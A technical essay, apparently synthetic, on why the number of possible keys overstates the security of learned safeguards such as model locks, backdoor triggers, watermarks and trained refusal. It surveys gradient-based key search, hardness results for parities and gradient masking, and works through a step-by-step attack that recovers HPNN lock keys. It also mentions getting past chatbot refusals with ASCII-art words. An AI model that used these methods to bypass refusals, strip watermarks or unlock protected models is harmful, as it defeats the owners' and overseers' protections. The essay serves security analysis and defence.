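# Why search-space size overstates the security of learned safeguards

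## What the number of possible keys does and does not measure

A learned safeguard is a protection that relies on the behaviour of a trained neural network, a program whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Some keep strangers from using a model, some mark a model's output so that its owner can recognise it later, and some get a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Designers often defend these safeguards by arguing that there are too many possible keys or inputs for anyone to try them all. Their count of the possibilities is usually correct, but it predicts how much work an attack takes only if the attacker can do no better than guess, and attackers can often do much better.

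### Four safeguards and who is searching

To lock a model, its owner trains or edits the network so that it works properly only with a secret key, then keeps the key in a tamper-proof chip or uses it to scramble the inputs. The searcher is an attacker who has obtained the model and wants to run it without permission. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a locking scheme for large language models, assumes that this attacker has all the weights, a small part of the training data and a working copy to query, but not the key.

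A hidden trigger is an input pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a prompt, that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. A model with such a trigger has a backdoor. The attacker who planted the trigger already knows it, so the one searching for it is usually a defender, such as a company checking whether a model it downloaded is safe. A large search space therefore protects the attacker, unless the defender finds a shortcut through it.

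A watermark is a statistical mark in a model's output or weights that the holder of a key can detect. It does not stop anyone from using the model and, as Li and colleagues point out, can only supply evidence of ownership afterwards. The searcher wants to remove the mark, or to forge it on material the model never produced.

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, a behavior called trained refusal. Nobody chooses a key for this safeguard, but an attacker still searches the enormous space of possible prompts for one that gets an answer anyway. The US standards agency NIST (2025) gives an example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Chatbots that blocked a forbidden word in plain English gave out harmful information when the word was drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters.

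### Counting keys

Cryptographers measure the number of possible keys in bits. A key of k binary digits has 2^k possible values, so a 10-bit key has 1,024, and each further bit doubles the number. Taking the base-2 logarithm converts any other count to bits. Ten tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2^156 different strings, so a ten-token trigger comes from a space of about 156 bits.

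The lock for image classifiers in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021) shows how fast the number of possible keys grows. It uses a key to transform each small block of a picture before the picture reaches the network. A block of 4 by 4 pixels in three colours holds 48 values. If the key determines whether to invert each value, there are 2^48 possible keys. If the key shuffles the values instead, there are 48 factorial, or about 2^203. With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, there are 2^768 possible inversion keys.

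These are nominal key spaces, which count the keys possible on paper. A real system may use far fewer. MaungMaung and Kiya drew their experimental keys from a random number generator that starts from a 64-bit number, so it could have produced at most 2^64 different keys, however large the blocks. Different keys can also have the same effect. Li and colleagues shuffle values inside the network with small switches, each set by one key bit. A group of four values takes six switches, which gives 64 keys, but four values have only 24 possible orders.

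### What exhaustive search assumes

The simplest attack is exhaustive search, or brute force, which tries each key in turn until one works. If every key is equally likely to be the right one, the attacker expects to try about half of them, so a k-bit key takes about 2^(k-1) guesses. The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography* (Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, 1997) gives the figure for DES, an old encryption standard with a 56-bit key, as 2^55 trial decryptions. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about fourteen months, and a 128-bit key would take around 5 × 10^21 years.

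Menezes and colleagues treat key length as an upper bound on a cipher's security, because exhaustive search always succeeds eventually but a faster attack may exist. The word "bits" can cause confusion here, since people also use it to measure the work an attack requires. Under the definition behind NIST's *security strength*, a system has S bits of security if breaking it takes roughly 2^S operations. That figure depends on the best attack, so it can't be found by counting keys.

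Four things have to hold before 2^(k-1) is the real cost:

- Only one key works.
- A wrong guess reveals nothing except that it was wrong.
- The attacker cannot test part of the key separately from the rest.
- The attacker cannot get what they want without the key.

Cryptographers design ciphers with these conditions in mind. Ordinary neural network training does nothing to produce them, so the designer of a learned safeguard has to establish each one separately.

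### When one key in a million works

Suppose that one key in every million opens a lock well enough to be useful. About 1.1 million keys work if the lock has 2^40 possible keys, and about 3.4 × 10^32 work if it has 2^128. An attacker who picks keys at random needs about a million tries on average in both cases, because each try has the same one-in-a-million chance, so the extra 88 bits do not slow this attack. The chance of having found a working key is 63% after a million tries and 99% after 4.6 million.

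If W out of N possible keys work and the attacker never repeats a guess, finding a working key takes (N + 1)/(W + 1) tries on average. With one working key, that is about half the key space, the usual brute-force figure. With many working keys, it is close to N/W, so the difficulty of the search depends on the share of keys that work. If one key in a million works, the safeguard provides about 20 bits of security, however long the key is.

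Designers usually lengthen a key by protecting more values, but the number of working keys can grow with the total, or even faster. In a ten-class image test of MaungMaung and Kiya's inversion lock, random wrong keys gave 13% accuracy in the version with 2^48 possible keys and 88% in the version with 2^768. The right key gave about 93% in both.

The number of working keys also depends on how much accuracy the searcher will accept. Wrong keys can pass a test on an ordinary cipher too, and Menezes and colleagues call these false alarms. Such a key will almost certainly fail when checked against another message whose encrypted form the attacker knows. But testing on more images will not rule out a wrong key that really does give a lock 88% accuracy, because that key works for anyone who accepts 88%.

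### Terms for a guided search

An attacker who wants to do better than guessing needs a measure of progress. A loss measures how far an output is from the one wanted, and the attacker tries to lower it. For a lock, the loss might be the error rate on a set of labelled examples. The gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the inputs or the key values change. For a loss L and key values k1 to kn, it is the list of slopes ∂L/∂k1 to ∂L/∂kn. Key bits can only be 0 or 1, so the attacker first lets them take values in between, which is known as relaxation. The attacker then moves every value a small step in the direction that lowers L, computes the slopes again and repeats.

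White-box access means access to a model's weights, which lets an attacker calculate gradients directly. (NIST uses the term more broadly, for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data.) Black-box access means access only to inputs and outputs, which makes a guided search harder but still possible. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can change an input slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in the score. NIST also lists attacks for systems that return only a final label, such as random walks along the boundary between two labels.

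An oracle is a working copy of the protected system that the attacker can query but not inspect. In Li and colleagues' work, it is a cloud service or a chip with the correct key inside. The attacker runs the same text through the oracle and through the locked model with a trial key, then uses the difference between the two outputs as the loss. An attacker may therefore have both white-box access to the locked model and black-box access to the oracle.

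An attack on a key can be judged by fidelity, the share of the original key that the attacker recovers exactly, or by accuracy, how well the model works with the recovered key. (MaungMaung and Kiya use "fidelity" for the model's performance.) *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (Basak, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a lock whose key comes from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip. The attack recovered about 85% of the 256 key bits, and the model then read handwritten digits with 93% accuracy, compared with 96% originally. Low fidelity would not have meant much by itself, because random guessing gets about half the bits right. High fidelity does not guarantee a working model either. *LIPSTICK* (2024), a paper on locks for computer chips, notes that a designer can build a lock in which a key with only a few wrong bits still badly corrupts the output.

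### How the assumptions fail

Many keys may work, which is common when the searcher doesn't need the original. Someone trying to get past a chatbot's refusal will take any prompt that succeeds, and a defender may be able to expose a backdoor with a pattern that only resembles the real trigger. Still, a large number of working keys does not always make guessing practical. The attack by Basak and colleagues matched a 256-bit key in 217 places on average. About 2^154 keys match a given key in at least that many places. If all of those keys worked and no others did, they would make up only one key in 2^102, and random guessing would be hopeless, yet the attack took about seven minutes.

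The search by Basak and colleagues was quick because every guess received a score. They tried both values of a key bit, measured the model's accuracy each time and kept the better value, without calculating gradients. Any score that tends to improve as the key gets closer to a working one will do, and a gradient provides many such comparisons at once. This could greatly reduce the number of guesses needed. A wrong guess at a 128-bit key normally rules out one key, but if each test could rule out half of the remaining keys, 128 tests would be enough.

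The same attack relied on testing parts of the key separately. Testing a 256-bit key in blocks of G bits takes 2^G × 256/G trials, which is 512 trials for single bits and 8,192 for blocks of eight. Ciphers can have this weakness too. Encrypting a message twice with DES, under two independent keys, gives 2^112 possible key pairs, but Menezes and colleagues describe how an attacker with a known message and its encrypted form can avoid trying them all. The attacker encrypts the message under all 2^56 possible first keys and stores the results, then decrypts the encrypted form under all 2^56 possible second keys and looks for matches among the stored results. About 2^48 pairs match by chance, and a second known message eliminates nearly all of them. The search takes on the order of 2^56 operations instead of 2^112, though it needs storage for 2^56 entries.

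An attacker can sometimes learn about the key from leaked information before making any guess. A newspaper cryptogram, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, has 26 factorial possible keys, or about 2^88. People still solve these puzzles by hand, because the most common letters in the original text become the most common symbols in the puzzle. An attacker can find similar clues in the weights of a locked model if the owner adjusted them to suit the key. Li and colleagues add a random transformation to their lock partly to hide such clues.

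Finally, the attacker may succeed without the key, and a longer key does not in itself make this harder. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if it restores the model's function, whether or not the attacker learns the key. The attacker can retrain the stolen model until it works with a wrong key, or with none. The attacker can also use distillation, which means training a replacement on the outputs of the original. Li and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the whole locked part of their model this way. The equivalent attack on a watermark is to alter the text or image until the detector no longer finds the mark.

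## When a gradient reveals the key and when it does not

An attacker trying to find the key needs wrong guesses to reveal something about it, and the key's length does not determine whether they do. Two locks with keys of equal length, and only one working key each, can differ by a factor of about 10^36 in the effort needed to attack them.

### Two 128-bit locks

Suppose a graded lock has a 128-bit key and returns a loss equal to the fraction of bits that are wrong in each guess. An attacker can find the key in 129 queries by trying any key, noting the loss, and then flipping the bits one at a time. If a flip lowers the loss by 1/128, the new bit is right, and if it raises the loss by the same amount, the old bit was right. Better strategies need fewer queries. *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011) treats the task as a two-colour version of the code-breaking game Mastermind,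 where the number of guesses needed for n bits grows only in proportion to n/log n.

A pass-fail lock opens for the right key and gives the same failure message for every other key, whether the key is wrong in one bit or 100. Researchers call this the Needle problem, after the needle in a haystack. The attacker needs about 2^127 guesses, as many as a brute-force search, and *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) gives this as a lower limit for every method that learns only from the lock's answers.

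Scores help just as much with words. Suppose a defender could guess a ten-token trigger and learn how many tokens were correct. Trying all 50,000 tokens at each position in turn would take about half a million queries, even though there are about 2^156 possible triggers.

### Turning bits and words into continuous values

To use a gradient, the attacker first has to relax the key into continuous values, and how they do this depends on whether the key is made of bits or words, or is a shuffle.

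For a single bit, the attacker picks any real number u and sets the key value to sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), which lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when u is large and close to 0 when u is very negative. If the key values are +1 and −1, as in locks that flip signs inside a network, the attacker uses tanh(u) instead, which lies between −1 and +1. The attacker adjusts u by following the gradient and rounds the key value at the end.

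To use a gradient, the attacker has to represent a choice among words as a list of numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a one-hot vector represents each token as a single 1 and 49,999 zeros. The attacker replaces this vector with 50,000 positive numbers that add up to 1, which describe a mixture of tokens. A language model can process the mixture because its first step turns each token into a vector, and the attacker can average those vectors using the 50,000 numbers as weights.

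The mixture is usually produced with the softmax function. Each token i has a score a_i and gets a share e^(a_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(a_j/τ), where the temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the top token gets 0.993. Picking only the highest-scoring token would give a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a small change in the scores usually doesn't change which token scores highest. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) explains that softmax has nonzero gradients, and that lowering the temperature during the search brings the mixture closer to a single choice. A variant from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) adds random noise to the scores so that the search samples different choices.

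Shuffles take one more step. A table of zeros and ones can describe any reordering of 48 values, with a row for each new position, a column for each old position and exactly one 1 in every row and column. The relaxed table holds fractions, and every row and column still adds up to 1. An attacker can make one by starting with positive numbers and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until they all add up to 1.

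A relaxed search may end on a mixture that matches no real key or word, and rounding that mixture to a real one can push the loss back up.

Relaxing the bits to continuous values can't supply information that the lock's output doesn't contain. In the graded lock, each relaxed value has a slope of −1/128 if the correct bit is 1 and +1/128 if it is 0, so a single gradient reveals the whole key. For the pass-fail lock, the attacker could treat each relaxed value as the probability that the bit is 1, and use the chance that a key drawn this way fails as the loss. With every probability at one half, the slopes again have the right signs, but each has a magnitude of only 2^-127, or about 6 × 10^-39. An attacker who estimates them by trying random keys will see only failures until one of the keys opens the lock.

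### Why a larger class can weaken the gradient

The pass-fail lock is an extreme case because it returns almost no information. A safeguard can also give a detailed output for every key and still produce a useless gradient. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a theorem about such cases in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), where more possibilities do make the search harder.

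In terms of keys, the setting is as follows. A secret key selects one target function h from a class H with |H| members. The attacker sees inputs x together with the outputs h(x), and trains a model p_w with adjustable weights w to reproduce them. The loss F_h(w) is the average error over the inputs. For any given weights, the theorem measures how much the gradient of this loss depends on which target is the secret one:

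Var(H, F, w) = E_h ‖∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)‖²

Here E_h is an average over all the targets in H, h′ is another target drawn from the same class, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If this variance is zero, the gradient is the same for every key, so following it can't tell the attacker anything about the right one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The square of each target's output averages at most 1, and any two different targets are uncorrelated, meaning that the average of h(x)h′(x) over the inputs is zero.
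- The model's output is differentiable with respect to its weights, and the squared length of that gradient averages at most G(w)² over the inputs.
- The loss is half the squared error, or else a classification loss r(p_w(x)·h(x)) for targets that are always +1 or −1, where r changes no faster than its argument.

Under these conditions, Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)²/|H|.

The proof for squared error uses g(x), the list of slopes of the model's output with respect to each weight. The gradient of the loss is the average of p_w(x)g(x) minus the average of h(x)g(x), and only the second average depends on the key. Each of its entries is the correlation between the target and one slope function g_j. A single function can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another, just as an arrow can't point along many perpendicular axes at once. Because the targets are uncorrelated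 with one another, the squared correlations of g_j with all of them add up to at most the average of g_j(x)², so their mean over the targets is at most that average divided by |H|. Summing over the weights gives the bound.

With 2^128 uncorrelated targets, the part of the gradient that depends on the key is typically at most G(w)/2^64 in size. Estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² samples. If G(w) is 1, the attacker therefore needs roughly 2^128 examples to detect this part, which is no better than trying every key.

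The theorem applies to any architecture, but it describes one setting of the weights at a time and averages over the possible keys. Its weakness for a lock designer is that it requires the targets to be uncorrelated. Random wrong keys came close to opening the largest version of MaungMaung and Kiya's inversion lock, so the functions selected by different keys must have been very similar, and the theorem offers no protection in that case.

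### Random parities

Parity functions meet the condition exactly. The key is a string v of d bits that marks some positions in a d-bit input x. The output is +1 if the input has an even number of 1s at the marked positions and −1 if it has an odd number. With the key 1010, for example, the input 1110 has two 1s at marked positions, so the output is +1.

If the attacker guesses 1011 instead, one bit of the key is wrong, and the outputs differ on the half of inputs whose fourth bit is 1. With a longer key, a guess with 50 wrong bits would also give different outputs on exactly half of the inputs. Any two of the 2^d parities are uncorrelated, so a guess close to the right key is no better than one far from it. The variance of the gradient is at most G(w)²/2^d.

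The key can be relaxed directly by replacing the parity with a product of factors 1 − 2k_i·x_i, one for each position. This product gives the right output whenever every k_i is 0 or 1. When every k_i is one half, any factor with x_i = 1 is zero, so the slope of the product with respect to the key is zero except on inputs with exactly one 1. For d = 30, only about one random input in 36 million has exactly one 1.

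Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested this in practice by training a network with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. The layer was ten times as wide as the input, and just over one and a half times is enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the input length d grew, and around d = 30 the network did no better than random guessing in a reasonable time. An ordinary computer could test all of the parities on 30 bits, since there are only about a billion.

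In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) got a similar result with images. They coloured each square of a 13 by 13 grid black with probability one half, and trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 such images to predict whether the number of black squares was even. The network fit the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

That experiment involved no secret, because the label always depended on all 169 squares. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, later proved that training can fail on a fixed parity even when the parity is publicly known, so a function that is hard to learn does not necessarily contain a secret. For a network with one hidden layer, standard random starting weights and a little random noise added to each step, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with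 the number of bits in the parity.

### Averages and individual examples

The statistical query model explains why so many methods fail on parities. In this model, a learner submits a bounded function q(x, y) of an input and its label and receives the average of that function to within a tolerance τ, without ever seeing individual examples. The gradient of a loss over all the data is a list of such averages, so limits on statistical queries suggest limits on gradient descent.

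*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the intuition for parities, using queries that measure how well some function of the input correlates with the label. Each query can have a correlation of at least τ, the tolerance, with at most 1/τ² parities out of the 2^d possible. If the secret is any other parity, zero is an answer within the tolerance, and the learner rules out only those few. The learner therefore needs roughly 2^d·τ² queries, which is about 2^108 for 128 bits and a tolerance of 0.001.

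Yet a parity without noise is easy to find by linear algebra. Each example gives one equation about the key bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the key has three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 give odd, even and even counts. Then v1 + v2 = 1, v2 + v3 = 0 and v1 + v2 + v3 = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last gives v3 = 1, so v2 = 1 and v1 = 0. For a 128-bit key, slightly more than 128 random examples are almost certain to be enough, and solving the equations takes around two million elementary steps. Abbe and Sandon's 1,000 pictures were several times as many as this method needs for 169 squares. An attacker who can choose the inputs doesn't need algebra, because an input with a single 1 reveals the key bit at that position.

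A lock based on parities would resist gradient attacks completely and still be worthless, because linear algebra can recover its key. Linear algebra combines individual examples exactly, while a gradient averages them, which destroys the information about the key.

If noise makes some fixed fraction of the labels wrong, the equations contradict one another and elimination breaks down. The best-known algorithm for the noisy problem, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, takes 2^(O(d/log d)) time, which Zhao describes as far faster than brute force but still far from polynomial. Researchers commonly assume that no efficient algorithm exists. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the assumption that, for large d, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret with constant probability. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's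 Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), a related conjecture for noisy parities that use only k of n bits rules out any method that takes n^(o(k)) time, even with unlimited examples. These assumptions cover all efficient algorithms, as a secure lock requires, and a failed training run is much weaker evidence of security.

Statistical queries are an imperfect guide even to gradient methods. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small batch. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that with a specially designed network and starting weights, this method can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. The network does so by simulating another algorithm, such as linear algebra, during training. Gradient descent cannot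 match this if its gradients are averaged over all the data and slightly noisy. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that the result for stochastic gradient descent depends on how precisely gradients are calculated relative to the batch size, because a large batch dilutes each example's contribution.

Such networks are highly artificial, but Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, describe a much simpler problem on which the statistical query model is misleading. Suppose the label is a copy of one of d input bits, and the learner must find out which one. Their limit on statistical queries predicts that the work required grows as a power of d, but stochastic gradient descent on a simple two-layer network needs only on the order of log d steps. They call the link between statistical queries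 and ordinary training a heuristic, so a designer who relies on it has evidence about some attacks but no guarantee against others.

### What "smooth" has to mean

A smooth loss landscape is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attacker's search to succeed. In mathematics, "smooth" usually means that a function has derivatives and no sudden jumps. People often cite this property to explain why learned safeguards are weak, reasoning that an attacker can follow a neural network's smooth loss landscape downhill.

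Barzilai and Shamir show that a smooth target is not enough for gradient descent to find the key. Their target is sin(u·x), where u is a secret d-dimensional vector of length √d. They proved that plain stochastic gradient descent on a broad class of two-layer networks, with small steps and normally distributed inputs, makes almost no progress for at least exp(d^(1/3)) steps once d is large enough. This holds even when the network is itself built from sine functions. Training fails because the loss landscape is so nearly flat that random variation between examples swamps the slope and the weights wander, not because the landscape is full of false valleys.

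The opposite case is a staircase function, which is flat except at its jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a model containing such a function by leaving that derivative out of the update, as if the staircase were a straight line. This worked better than the other methods they tried. Higher steps still went with higher inputs, so the error was enough to determine which way to move.

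For a gradient to guide the search, keys closer to a working one must, on average, behave more like it, and the improvement must be large enough to measure from where the search begins. "Closer" can mean fewer wrong bits or a smaller distance between relaxed values, as long as the attacker can move in that direction. In the graded lock, each correct bit lowers the loss by 1/128, whereas in the pass-fail lock and in parities, a key with one wrong bit is no better than a random key.

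Abbe and Sandon's 2018 paper introduced a related quantity called cross-predictability. It is the square of the average of F(x)F′(x) over the inputs, averaged over random pairs of functions F and F′ from the class. For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, its maximum is 1, reached if all the functions are the same. For random parities on n bits, it is 2^-n. If every parity uses exactly k of the n bits, it is one divided by the number of ways to choose those k bits, which is about 1/341,000 for 3 bits out of 128 and about 2^-124 for 64 out of 128. When cross-predictability is tiny, gradient descent with a little noise fails.

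A high average correlation between keys' behaviour does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. All the wrong keys of a pass-fail lock behave identically, so they are perfectly correlated, but trying them gives no indication of which direction leads to the right key. For an attack to succeed, the correlation must rise as the search approaches a working key. The average over all pairs does not show whether this happens, so it can only rule an attack out.

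A gradient can also reveal the key when the loss is not convex. In a convex loss, any point that is lowest in its surroundings is lowest overall. The graded lock stops being convex once the attacker writes its bits as tanh(u), because the curve for each bit bends one way and then the other, but the curve still slopes down towards the correct value everywhere. A search can also succeed on a loss with many valleys if several of them contain working keys.

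Abbe and Sandon believe that functions of images and sounds usually have the correlations that parities lack. The objects in a photograph are related to whether the scene is outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably correlates slightly with that pixel's colour, and training can build on the correlation. This is a plausible reason to expect a lock made of ordinary network layers to behave gradually, but it doesn't prove that any particular lock will. A designer can also add a component that lacks these correlations, such as a trigger that requires a valid digital signature.

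### Gradient masking

The way a gradient is calculated can also make it useless. Suppose the designer of the graded lock rounds every relaxed key value to 0 or 1 before using it. Small changes to the values then leave the loss the same, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who tries only gradient descent will conclude that the lock is secure, even though flipping bits still finds the key in 129 queries.

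This is an example of gradient masking, which misled many researchers working on adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented, without proof, as able to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on gradients that were hard to use. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on image changes set in the original papers. Under their attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and was 55% for the seventh.

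They found three causes and an answer to each. One cause was that some defences contained steps with no derivative, or a misleading one. A typical example is a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. Because the cleaned image is close to the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step had left the image unchanged, much like the trick for the staircase function. The attacker still has to run the real step when computing the defence's output, because replacing it there as well made the attack far less effective, or useless.

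Other defences made random changes to the input or the network, so the gradient varied between runs. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random changes. The remaining cause was a long chain of repeated computations, which can make a gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. For this, they expressed the input in terms of new variables, chosen so that the chain left the input unchanged, and searched over those variables instead.

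Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for masking. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box attacks, because the attacker has more information. Repeated small steps should beat a single large one, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient search finds none. Allowing larger changes to the image should make the attack more successful, and with no limit on the changes it should always succeed. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably working badly, and its failure to break the defence is weak evidence that the defence is secure.

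Researchers soon began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this was a mistake, because the signs do not catch every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases. The checks remain in use. For instance, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses them to argue that its proposed defence does not depend on masking.

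The problem has returned with newer techniques. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on adversarial robustness, describes defences that use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove an attacker's changes from a picture. Attackers got incorrect gradients through the model's many steps until Kassis and colleagues worked out how to differentiate through those steps correctly. The review found no single procedure that detects masking across all the settings it considered, which include randomised defences and AI agents.

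## Locks that flip signs inside a network

Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN) is a lock in which each bit of a secret key controls the sign of one value inside a network. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed it in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (2020) so that an owner could publish a model that anyone could download but only people with the right chip could use. Li, Zhao and colleagues recovered every bit of keys as long as 196 bits in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (2024). On the larger networks they tested, random wrong keys worked almost as well as the correct one.

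### How HPNN works

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. The function in these experiments is ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. HPNN acts on the total just before that step. For a protected neuron with key bit K, the total becomes

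z = (−1)^K (A·x + b)

The neuron's total is A·x + b, where x is the list of values from the previous layer, A is the neuron's list of weights and b is its bias. A key bit of 0 leaves the total unchanged, and a key bit of 1 negates it. A wrong sign turns the neuron on when it should be off, and vice versa. If the total should be 3, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 3, and if the total should be −3, it outputs 3 instead of 0.

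The owner picks the key first and trains the network with the flips in place, so the weights adjust to that key. The key then goes into the customer's chip, which needs secure storage. Many cheaper devices lack this, as *RBNN* (2021), a paper on a competing lock, points out. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that using the published model without the key reduced accuracy by 73% to 80%.

The case for HPNN's security rested mainly on the computing power needed for retraining. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker who fine-tuned the model from a random wrong key would need more computing power than it takes to train a new one. A later attack used a genetic algorithm, which generates new keys from the best guesses so far, but it also reached only low accuracy. Because the weights had adapted to the key, an attacker also couldn't simply remove the lock, as they can with some locks that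 scramble a network's inputs. Four years after HPNN appeared, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) still described it as a strong form of protection.

However, the published file contains every number in the working network except for one sign per protected neuron, because negating a neuron's total is the same as negating its bias and all the weights that feed it. An attacker without the weights has a much harder job. Li and colleagues note that the best method for reconstructing a ReLU network from queries alone needed more than 2^21 queries (about two million) to recover part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons.

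### Testing a single key bit

The attacker in Li and colleagues' paper has downloaded the model's architecture and all its weights, and owns a chip that contains the key. They can send the chip any input and read the numbers it returns, but they can't read the key. The attacker needs no training data, whereas HPNN's designers had assumed an attacker with some.

The attack works because flipping the sign of a neuron's input total doesn't move the point where the neuron switches on. A ReLU switches where that total is zero, and negating zero still gives zero. The flip only changes which side of that point the neuron is active on. An attacker can therefore find the switching point from the published weights, without knowing the key bit, and then query the chip on each side of it.

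Suppose the first layer has two neurons whose totals, before any flips, are x1 + x2 − 3 and x1 − x2. At the input (2, 1) these are 0 and 1, so the first neuron is at its switching point. Moving to (2.1, 1.1) raises the first total to 0.2 and leaves the second at 1. If the chip's output changes, the first neuron is on when its total is positive, so its key bit is 0. If the output changes only when the attacker moves the other way, to (1.9, 0.9), the key bit is 1. The second neuron's key bit doesn't affect the test, because its total stays at 1 in both moves.

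The attacker can find a switching point without querying the chip. They pick a random line through the input space and calculate the neuron's total at points along it. Once two neighbouring points give totals with opposite signs, the attacker keeps halving the gap between them until the total is close enough to zero.

The attacker then needs a direction v that changes this neuron's total and no other in the layer. To find it, the attacker solves A·v = e, where A now holds the whole layer's weights and e is a list with a 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for the rest. For a deeper layer, the attacker works out which earlier neurons are on at the switching point. As long as none of them switches, all the layers so far act as a single linear map, whose matrix the attacker can use as A.

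The change also has to reach the output, which it can do through an unbroken path of active neurons. Most neurons feed many others, so Li and colleagues expect a neuron with no such path to be rare.

### Recovering the key layer by layer

A neuron's switching point depends on the signs in earlier layers, which affect the values that reach it, but not on the signs in its own layer or later ones. The attacker can therefore recover the first layer's key bits, treat them as known, and move on to the second. As with testing a key in blocks, this alone would shrink a brute-force search. If the attacker can check each layer separately, a 128-bit key spread evenly over eight layers takes at most 8 × 2^16 checks, or about 524,000, instead of up to 2^128.

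The single-bit test often fails when a layer has more neurons than the input or an earlier layer. The attacker then has fewer independent directions to move in than neurons to isolate, so they can't change each neuron's total separately. Inactive neurons also block some of these directions, and in a network with random weights about half the neurons are inactive for any given input.

To recover the remaining key bits, Li and colleagues let each unknown sign take any value between −1 and 1 and query the chip on random inputs. They then use gradient descent to reduce the squared difference between the locked model's outputs and the chip's, keeping the weights and the recovered key bits fixed.

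This search can get bits wrong, and a single wrong bit can ruin the attack on every later layer. Before moving on, the attacker uses the recovered bits to calculate where neurons in the next layer should switch, then queries the chip at several points around each of those places. The outputs lie on one flat surface if no neuron switches nearby, and a bend in the surface shows that one does. The attacker accepts the recovered bits if bends appear at most of the predicted places. The last hidden layer has no ReLU layer after it, so the attacker compares the chip's outputs directly with those of the recovered model.

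If a layer fails the check, the attacker flips the bits that the relaxed search left least certain, first one at a time, then in pairs, and so on, until the layer passes.

Li and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends with a correct key, but their proof allows up to 2^n checks for a layer with n key bits, as many as brute force on that layer would need. The proof also assumes that wrong keys never pass the check, which they consider almost certain in a space with so many dimensions. The attack runs faster when the relaxed search leaves fewer mistakes, and they could only find out how many it leaves by experiment.

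### What the attack recovered

Li and colleagues locked four kinds of network with HPNN. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network with two hidden layers, and LeNet, a small image classifier, classified handwritten digits. An 18-layer ResNet and a vision transformer sorted small colour photographs into ten classes. Each network was tested with three key sizes, and the full attack recovered every key bit in all twelve cases on a workstation with one graphics card. The table gives the results for the longer keys, both for the full attack and for a gradient search over the whole key at once.

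| Network | Key bits | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, random wrong keys | Bits found by gradient search alone | Time for full attack | Queries for full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 87.6% | 0.35 s | 444 |
| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 85.9% | 10 s | 1,464 |
| ResNet | 128 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 58.6% | 347 s | 28,096 |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 56.6% | 1,247 s | 122,744 |
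| Vision transformer | 128 | 98.9% | 98.4% | 54.7% | 1,445 s | 18,912 |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 54.6% | 6,705 s | 95,808 |

In the MLP, each layer is narrower than the one before, so the single-bit test could find the whole key. A 32-bit key took 156 queries, a 64-bit key 252 and a 128-bit key 444. These counts fit a formula of three queries per key bit plus a fixed 60.

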